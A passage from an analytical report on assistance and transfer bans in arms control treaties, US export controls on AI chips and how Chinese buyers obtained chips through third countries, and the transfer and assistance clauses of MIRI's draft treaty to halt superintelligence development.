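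Australia's 2012 law follows Article 21(4) closely. An Australian in a joint operation with a non-party commits an offence only by using, making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, or by expressly requesting their use when Australia alone controls the choice of munitions. This list omits assistance, so the law treats paragraph 4 as a complete list of what is forbidden in joint operations. A separate section lets the forces of non-parties keep cluster munitions on bases, ships and aircraft in Australia. The government said its policy was not to approve such stocks, but a later government could change that policy without changing the law.

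Canada's 2014 law goes further in one respect by expressly protecting a Canadian commander who directs a joint operation in which an ally may use cluster munitions. New Zealand's 2009 law is narrower. It protects soldiers from prosecution "merely" for taking part in operations with a non-party, so they can still be prosecuted if they help in a more specific way.

Because of these differences, Australian and New Zealand officers in the same multinational headquarters could lawfully do different jobs. The differences also affected diplomacy around the convention's second review conference, in 2020 and 2021, when Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Lithuania cited Article 21 to argue against condemning all new use of cluster munitions. Article 21 does not require states to withhold such condemnation, and its second paragraph obliges them to make their best efforts to discourage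 states outside the convention from using the weapons.

### American stocks on British territory

At least 34 parties and signatories read the Convention on Cluster Munitions as banning both the transit and the foreign stockpiling of these weapons. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom have taken the opposite view. As under the Mine Ban Treaty, the ban on transfer does not resolve the disagreement, because it applies only if both ownership and control change. The duty to destroy stocks is even narrower than the Mine Ban Treaty's, since it covers weapons under a party's "jurisdiction and control" rather than its "jurisdiction or control".

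The British government nevertheless asked the United States to remove its cluster munitions from British territory by 2013. According to a May 2009 cable from American diplomats in London, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, a Foreign Office official suggested that Britain could grant temporary exceptions for particular missions if the United States later wanted to bring cluster munitions back, including to Diego Garcia. The official also advised against settling the arrangement until Parliament had approved the convention, so that exceptions would not complicate what ministers told members about the removal. The Foreign Office denied misleading Parliament.

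The United States removed its stocks from Britain and Norway during 2010, so the two governments may never have used such an exception. The cable is still evidence that officials were planning around the treaty before it entered into force for Britain. Critics could have cited a general anti-circumvention clause against the plan. With only the assistance ban, they had to argue about whether permission to store a weapon helps anyone use it.

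Other cables place American cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Italy, Japan and Spain, all of which have joined the convention. Spain is among the states that think the convention bans foreign stockpiling. In 2024 campaigners still thought the United States might hold cluster munitions in Italy, the Netherlands and Spain (Common Dreams (2024)).

### From Germany to Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and neither belongs to the convention. In July 2023 the United States announced the first of at least seven transfers of these weapons to Ukraine. A year later the German broadcaster NDR reported that some of the artillery shells had come from a US Army depot at Miesau in western Germany and had crossed Germany, which is a party to the convention, and Poland, which is not.

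Germany could not easily rely on Article 21, because it had publicly taken the narrow view that the article creates no exception for assistance. It had not taken a side on transit. Its best argument is that it did nothing, because American forces moved American shells under long-standing arrangements for allied bases. Agule and colleagues had anticipated this defence in 2009, arguing that assistance can be passive, as when a state gives up responsibility for something it controls and so lets others do what is banned. Germany controls its own roads and railways, and it could not claim ignorance once journalists had published the route. But nobody has established that a party must stop an ally's convoy, and the seven governments that consider transit lawful would say it need not.

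No court or treaty body has ruled on the question. Parties can raise doubts about each other's compliance under Article 8 of the convention, but a draft prepared for the September 2026 review conference says that none had formally done so in the previous five years. That sentence is in square brackets because the parties had not yet agreed on it (Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026)). Some of the governments that object to transit are Germany's allies and also support Ukraine, which may explain why they have not used Article 8.

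A larger shipment could test the ban more directly. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Türkiye asked the United States for permission to transfer tens of thousands of American-made cluster munitions to Ukraine. Neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party to the ban, but Bulgaria is, and the plan to transfer almost 50,000 weapons involves private companies from all three countries, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

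Bulgaria would be in a weaker position than Germany. It has accepted the narrow reading of Article 21 and the ban on transit, and Article 9 requires it to prevent and punish banned activities by people under its jurisdiction. If a Bulgarian company bought the shells and shipped them through Bulgaria, the deal could count as a transfer. If the company only arranged the paperwork, the case would again depend on the assistance ban.

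### Whether investing in a manufacturer is assistance

Article 1(1)(c) may also cover investments by banks and pension funds. In 2002 a commission advising Norway's finance ministry considered the state petroleum fund's shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering, a company linked to antipersonnel mines. It concluded that even a modest investment could breach the Mine Ban Treaty because the treaty prohibits any form of assistance.

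The case is clearest for a loan that pays for a production line. It is weaker for shares, because a fund usually buys them from another investor and the manufacturer receives nothing. The purchase might slightly raise the share price and so make it cheaper for the company to raise money later, but that help is remote. The British government made this distinction in 2009, when a minister told Parliament that the planned law would ban direct but not indirect financing of cluster munitions. The distinction is harder to apply to a company that makes many products, because a general loan frees its other money for weapons, much as imported uranium freed India's own uranium.

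Governments that agreed about joint operations often disagreed about investment. The Cluster Munition Coalition's lists, which include some states that have signed but not ratified, show how little the three disputes overlap:

| Does the assistance ban cover it? | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Help during joint operations | At least 38, including Germany, Portugal and Sweden | Australia, Canada, Japan, United Kingdom |
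| Transit and foreign stockpiles | At least 34, including Bulgaria, France and Spain | Australia, Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Investment in producers | At least 38, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom | Germany, Japan, Sweden |

Sweden, for example, reads "assist" strictly for its soldiers and loosely for its investors, while Britain does roughly the reverse. This inconsistency suggests that each government based its reading on which activities it could do without, rather than on a general theory of what the word means. More than three dozen parties have not stated a view on any of the three questions.

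Eleven parties have banned investment in cluster munitions in their national laws, starting with Belgium in 2007. These bans have probably had some effect. Singapore Technologies Engineering, Lockheed Martin, Textron and several other companies in non-parties have stopped making cluster munitions, and the Coalition attributes this partly to questions from investors. Other pressures also contributed, such as the difficulty of getting American approval for exports, which Textron cited when it stopped in 2016.

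### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, has the strictest wording of the three. Article 1(1)(e) bans assistance "in any way" to anyone. Article 1(1)(g) forbids a party to allow "any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This second ban applies no matter who owns or controls the weapons, so it closes the gap that the NPT left for American bombs in Europe and Russian ones in Belarus.

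The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no interoperability clause. Article 18 preserves obligations under existing agreements only where they are "consistent with the Treaty", whereas START I exempted existing cooperation.

An ally of a nuclear state could still join, since nothing in the treaty bans alliances or joint conventional operations. The Philippines is a party and has a defence treaty with the United States. A NATO member that joined would have to give up much more, because it could not host American bombs, train its pilots to deliver them or plan their use. Escorting another country's nuclear bombers with conventional fighters would almost certainly be assistance. It is less clear whether a party could endorse a NATO statement that nuclear weapons are essential to the alliance's security, although doing so looks much like encouragement.

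In October 2016, the United States warned its NATO allies in a written paper that a ban on nuclear weapons could interfere with nuclear planning, training and the movement of nuclear forces. It urged them to vote against starting negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member that took part in the talks, and it voted against the treaty, which no NATO member has joined.

Adding a clause like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would not have been enough to persuade NATO's members to join. An ally can work with American forces for years without encountering cluster munitions, but NATO's members rely for their own defence on the threat of nuclear use, which Article 1(1)(d) of the nuclear treaty bans. A clause broad enough to bring them in would have had to permit the nuclear planning and hosting that the treaty's supporters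 most wanted to end.

The text also lacks the express ban on transit that some delegations wanted, so parties again have to ask whether allowing transit is assistance. Kazakhstan, which is a party, has a more concrete problem because it leases Russia a range at Sary-Shagan where Russia has tested missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads. The missiles are not nuclear weapons, but the tests help Russia maintain a nuclear force.

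### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025, becoming the first state to withdraw from a multilateral treaty that bans a whole class of weapons on humanitarian grounds. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

The assistance bans played little visible part in these decisions. Lithuania's ministers argued mainly that the country might need cluster munitions to stop a Russian invasion. When the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in March 2025, they spoke of giving their own forces more freedom to choose weapons. A government concerned mainly with working with American troops would not have needed to leave either treaty, because Lithuania had already used Article 21 to defend such cooperation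 and the Mine Ban Treaty's parties had accepted joint operations for more than 20 years.

Article 21 also does not explain why the cluster munitions convention lost one member while the Mine Ban Treaty lost five. Four of those five, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined the convention, so they could not leave it. The clause may well have helped to bring in Australia, Britain and Canada, which have stayed, but it gave no reason to join or stay to a state that wanted its own cluster munitions.

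In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and under Article 20(3) even a formal withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends, as Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* explains. At their meeting in December 2025 the parties affirmed that suspension was not allowed, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Ukraine is therefore still bound, and any party that helps it lay mines breaches Article 1(1)(c).

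Article 1(1)(c) no longer binds states that have left the treaty, such as Finland and Lithuania. In July 2025, officials from both said their countries planned to make antipersonnel mines for themselves and for Ukraine. Ukraine would break the treaty by acquiring them, but the general rule on complicity does not apply to a helper outside the treaty.

The withdrawals have also revived the old question about joint operations. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, Canada leads a NATO brigade in Latvia, and Britain leads a NATO battlegroup in Estonia. All three are still bound by the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no equivalent of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, while their hosts are now free to lay mines. Germany declared in 2002 that it would not support the planning or use of mines in a joint operation. Canada's 1998 orders forbid a combined force to use mines when a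 Canadian is in command, although a country outside the treaty may lay them for its own national purposes. If Latvia mines its border with Russia, Canadian officers will have to take account of the minefields in their defence plans, although they are not allowed to help plan the minefields themselves.

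## How US controls on AI chips have been evaded through third countries

No treaty yet bans an AI activity, so the best evidence on how restricted AI goods move between countries comes from US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors suited to training and running large AI models. Chinese buyers have still obtained or used many of these chips through other countries.

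### How American rules apply abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first of these controls on 7 October 2022 and extended them a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Most of the chips are made in Taiwan. American export law would not normally apply when a Taiwanese company ships its own product to Malaysia, but the United States applies it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule requires an American licence for a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and the item or its buyer is on a restricted list. Nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition because the factories depend on American tools.

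End-use rules, by contrast, depend on what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans. American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of the facts. Knowledge in this sense is easier to prove than the knowledge required by the general rule on complicity between states.

Two rules deal with foreign subsidiaries. The first, from November 2023, requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it is, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

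The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for most American goods. A listing used to cover only the organisation named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended each listing to any entity at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a Malaysian firm in which two listed companies each held 25 per cent. It would not cover a firm whose only listed shareholder held 49 per cent.

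The rule operated for only about six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, since the headquarters rule still covers chips. But it shows that a government may trade away a rule against evasion even if it thinks the rule is needed.

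### Resale through a buyer in Southeast Asia

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, its general manager in Taiwan and a third man with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China, as the Justice Department announced in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and passed them on. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, that company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks from late April 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

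If the allegations are true, the shipments to China were plainly illegal, but a sale to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand did not generally need a licence at the time. This was the weakness in the law, because no official had to examine the buyer before the servers left. The seller was supposed to notice warning signs, which does not work when the seller's own managers are part of the scheme. Prosecutors in a second case allege that three defendants tried to send chips to China through Thailand (Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

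The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Licensing lets an official review a sale before it happens, but the official still has to predict what the buyer will do later.

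### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and a newer B200 counts as more than two. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

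Epoch combined two estimates to reach this figure. The first started from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court filings and press reports describe as diverted or missing. Epoch lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected cases. The second adjustment has the larger effect. Epoch's median guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent, so the true total could be from 1.25 to 10 times what they detected. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

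The second approach estimated sales on the grey market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got a median of about 700,000.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk then extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch converts all three to the same unit:

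| H100-equivalents smuggled (median, 90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The ranges overlap a good deal, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Epoch borrowed much of its grey-market method from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

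Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port on their way from somewhere else, so the gap can't establish the amount. But smuggling would fit the pattern, because selling these chips is legal in China and importers would have had no reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs.

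### Nvidia's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. His testimony settles whether smuggling happens but gives little indication of how much.

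Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage or somewhere else, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

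Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. This denial does not rule out liability, because under the US definition of knowledge, a seller who was aware of a high probability of diversion can be liable without believing it would happen. Nothing in the testimony shows that Nvidia was aware of such a probability, and Huang maintained that the company had complied with the law. He also argued that no company can stop smuggling alone, which is plausible, since a manufacturer has little control over a server after two or three resales.

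The investigation continues, and the committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### Subsidiaries outside China

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if its subsidiary in Malaysia can legally buy them and keep them there. The headquarters rule of November 2023 was supposed to prevent this, but for about a year many in the industry were unsure whether it still applied.

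The confusion arose because the outgoing Biden administration had moved the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* treats the announcement as an opening for Chinese companies.

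It is unclear how many chips they bought this way. One unnamed source gave the South China Morning Post a guess of hundreds of thousands, which Tom's Hardware repeated. A single unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the guess is right, this route may have supplied about as many chips in a year as Epoch estimates were smuggled in total in 2025.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement had applied all along, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. On this view, many of the purchases were illegal. But the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using the chips they had, so the subsidiaries could still benefit from the purchases. The government probably had little choice, since it had left the question unresolved for a year and the chips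 were in other countries.

The headquarters test clearly covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company, but it may not cover a Singapore company owned by several Chinese investors, because such a company might have no parent headquartered in China.

### Renting chips that stay abroad

A company can use chips without owning them. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. An Indonesian telecommunications company had bought the servers. Because the chips did not go to China and INF Tech did not own them, neither the restrictions on shipments nor the headquarters rule on buyers clearly applied. In April 2026 Epoch described Chinese use of foreign cloud computing as generally permitted, subject to checks on the customer and the end use.

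A customer who rents a chip remotely gets nearly all of what the controls were meant to restrict, the ability to train a model, even though the chip does not move. Arms control treaties have a similar gap. The Mine Ban Treaty's definition of a transfer, for example, leaves out mines that only pass through a country. The amount of computing rented this way is probably large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) and finds that foreign data centres and domestic chips together provide most of it.

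Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, raised reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By then, the government had issued its November 2026 rule, which requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another embargoed country. The rule does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

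The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works:

- **Threshold.** The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Indonesian cluster would have exceeded it several times over.
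- **Linked sites.** Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Later changes.** An operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing power to Chinese ones.
- **Small American content.** American export law usually ignores a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts. This exception does not apply here, so installing a chip in a foreign server does not free it from the rule.

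A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, enough for many separate jobs, if none of the operators served other Chinese customers. To train one large model on all 7,000, the company would have to connect the sites, which might then count as linked. The threshold therefore restricts large training runs more than it restricts the everyday use of finished models.

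Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the government makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. Treaty parties would face the same argument if they reinterpreted a transfer ban to cover remote access.

### Chips and tools from foreign manufacturers

The fourth route avoids buying American-designed chips. The Chinese company Huawei designs its own AI chips, but Chinese factories have struggled to make enough of them. Since 2020 the foreign direct product rule has in effect barred Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, from manufacturing for Huawei without a licence.

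In October 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does a chip's calculations, in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die, and had told the US government. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that TSMC had made more than two million such dies and that all of them had ended up with Huawei.

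The law barred TSMC from knowingly manufacturing for Huawei, but TSMC could accept an order from a designer that was not on the Entity List, and it could not tell from a die who would use it. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has therefore required manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for it or it has too few transistors. The November 2026 rule gives designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

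A presumption of this kind is promising for treaties too. A ban on assistance normally requires the accuser to show what a supplier knew, whereas this presumption requires the supplier to show that the product is harmless before shipping it. That means some delay and extra paperwork for honest customers.

A separate rule of December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covers manufacturing tools and parts. It extended American law to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. It also clarified the controls on software keys, without which some tools do not run. A machine already in China can therefore depend on a key whose later transfer still needs a licence. The government exempted equipment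 exported from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, which it expected to run their own controls, but not equipment exported from South Korea, Malaysia or Singapore.

### Distillation

A developer can also gain from a foreign model without acquiring chips or the model itself. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

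Chinese officials defended distillation in talks in July as a common technique that is not in itself illegal, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, but breaking these contract terms does not breach export law. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

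Export law would have difficulty dealing with distillation because the American company sells each answer to the public, and only a large collection of answers is valuable to a competitor. The United States does not even have a specific export control on model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run a model. The Diffusion Rule would have created one, but the government never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026. A treaty that banned the transfer of weights would also not cover distillation unless it separately addressed access to a model's answers.

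### Controls that other countries never accepted

All of this evidence comes from one country's attempt to keep a technology from a rival while continuing to develop it, so it is an imperfect guide to a treaty in which both countries had accepted the same limits.

The most important difference from a treaty is that China has never promised not to acquire advanced chips, and its government does not have to help the United States stop smuggling. Traders also have a strong incentive, because resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. If China had joined a treaty, its own law could prohibit the purchases and its police could close the grey market. Smuggling might then be much rarer than Epoch's figures suggest. But a government that signed and then cheated could do things that private smugglers cannot, such as hiding the chips in military sites, so the figures are not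 an upper limit.

The third countries have not agreed to the controls either. American officials can license a shipment to Malaysia, but they need Malaysia's permission to inspect a data centre there. The United States tries to make up for this with pressure, warning in its November 2026 rule that it may respond to countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions or stricter licensing. These threats may well persuade countries to cooperate, especially those that want American chips, but they give inspectors no right of entry. A treaty could provide that right, along with a shared list of controlled items that each party must enforce.

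American controls are also easier to change than a treaty. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. These included the H200, one of the chips in the Supermicro case. A Malaysian official asked in 2025 to spend money on stopping such chips could reasonably have wondered whether the US would soon allow their sale to China.

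A treaty would solve these problems only for countries that joined it. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI chips and Malaysia stayed out, Malaysia would have no obligation to enforce the limits, and both parties would have to rely on the licences, threats and requests for cooperation that the United States uses now.

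## Transfer and assistance clauses in draft AI treaties

Several researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI much as arms control treaties limit weapons. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects human extinction if developers use current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI put one version online, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues revised the text in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

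The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the controls.

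MIRI presents its draft as an illustration and admits that its staff are "not well-versed in international law". Negotiators could fix many of the gaps described below with a few words.

### Article I: "assist, or not impede"

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and not to "engage in or permit" activities that materially advance towards it. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent such development in non-party states.

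Scher and colleagues cite Article I of the NPT as their precedent. It forbids the treaty's nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, whereas their draft article forbids parties to obstruct those who try to stop a non-party. They argue that a ban on help would not be enough, because a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. They also cite a protocol on lasers designed to blind people as an example of a ban on a dangerous new technology.

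A party can comply with this duty just by not obstructing others' enforcement. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, confirms that Article I does not oblige parties to enforce the ban against non-parties. Suppose Norland and Sudland have joined and Tarnia has not. If Sudland imposes sanctions on Tarnia over its AI programme, Norland need not do the same. Norland could even keep trading with Tarnia if it could plausibly call the sanctions unreasonable, since the agreement does not define the word.

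A more serious problem is that the draft replaces the NPT's assistance ban instead of adding to it. If Norland paid for a prohibited training run in Tarnia, Sudland would have to argue that the payment itself "materially advances" towards superintelligence, or that Norland was seeking superintelligence "by any means". Both arguments are plausible, but the NPT's wording would have made them unnecessary.

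### Article VI: chips for parties only

Article VI is the non-transfer clause. Parties may sell or transfer AI chips and the equipment for making them only if the Coalition Technical Body authorises and tracks the sale. The rule depends on the item and on where the buyer is:

| Item | Buyer in a party state | Buyer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
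| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with authorisation |

The rule for chipmaking equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Executive Council therefore has to consider the risk of withdrawal before it approves a sale. Article XV also requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for this, and a government determined to leave might well refuse.

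The precedents cited for the transfer ban are the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, American chip controls and CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. The NPT is an imperfect precedent because Article III(2) allows nuclear sales to non-parties under safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer because it bans supplying Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties, and so gave governments a commercial reason to join.

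Read literally, Article VI does not cover most chip sellers. It provides that "no Party" sells or transfers chips, but most sellers are companies such as Nvidia, not governments. Article IV avoids this problem by forbidding parties to permit prohibited training by "any entity" within their jurisdiction. Article VI is clearly meant to cover companies too, since the draft's precedents include controls on private exporters, but a treaty should say so explicitly.

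Under the article, buyers are treated according to their location, so a Norland company's subsidiary in Tarnia would face a presumption of denial, while a Tarnian company's subsidiary in Norland could buy chips as easily as a local firm. This matters less than it would under American export controls, because any large cluster in Norland would be monitored, whoever owned it. For the same reason, MIRI accepts in its notes on the article that companies in non-party states may rent chips in party states over the internet, though it suggests that parties could ban this if necessary. The approach depends on inspectors being able to tell permitted uses from prohibited training, and the technology for that is at an early stage.

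Taiwan is the hardest case for a test based on location. Its manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, but Taiwan probably could not join a China-led treaty as a state. TSMC might then count as an entity "outside a Party State", and its orders for new machines would face a presumption of denial. Beijing could reply that Taiwan is part of China and so already inside a party state, a claim Taiwan's government would reject. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it treats the treaty as binding and accepts international inspections. This is a sensible solution, but Article VI would need an explicit provision for it.

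### Article VIII: helping with banned research

The Coalition Technical Body sorts sensitive research into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent. Under Article VIII, parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research, including by "funding, procuring, hosting ...", providing controlled tools or chips, or facilitating collaboration.

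This is clearer about know-how than the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which do not specify whether teaching or publishing can count as assistance. It also applies whether or not the recipient has promised anything. Scher and colleagues wrote the long list to cover projects split across countries. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government is responsible for its own part, regardless of what the others do. If the third country has not joined the treaty, the other two are still bound.

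The precedents for Article VIII come mainly from American domestic law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory, until the government releases it. Other precedents cited include the rule on deemed exports, the controls that restricted cryptography until 1996, and a 1951 law that lets the government keep patent applications secret. These examples show that a government can restrict research at home, but none is a treaty in which states promise each other to do so.

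The wording leaves several ways around the ban:

- **Controlled research.** The assistance ban covers only prohibited research. Norland could send controlled research to Tarnia, where nobody would have to monitor it.
- **Private helpers.** MIRI argued in a November 2025 post that the duty not to assist would "travel with people and organizations", but the ban is addressed only to parties. If a Norland foundation funds a laboratory in Tarnia, Sudland has to rely on Article I's promise not to "permit" dangerous activities.
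- **Training with known methods.** A large training run that uses published techniques is not obviously research, so helping a non-party with one may fall outside the ban.
- **Model weights.** Neither Article VI nor Article VIII mentions them. Norland could apparently give Tarnia a powerful model that it had trained before the agreement took effect.

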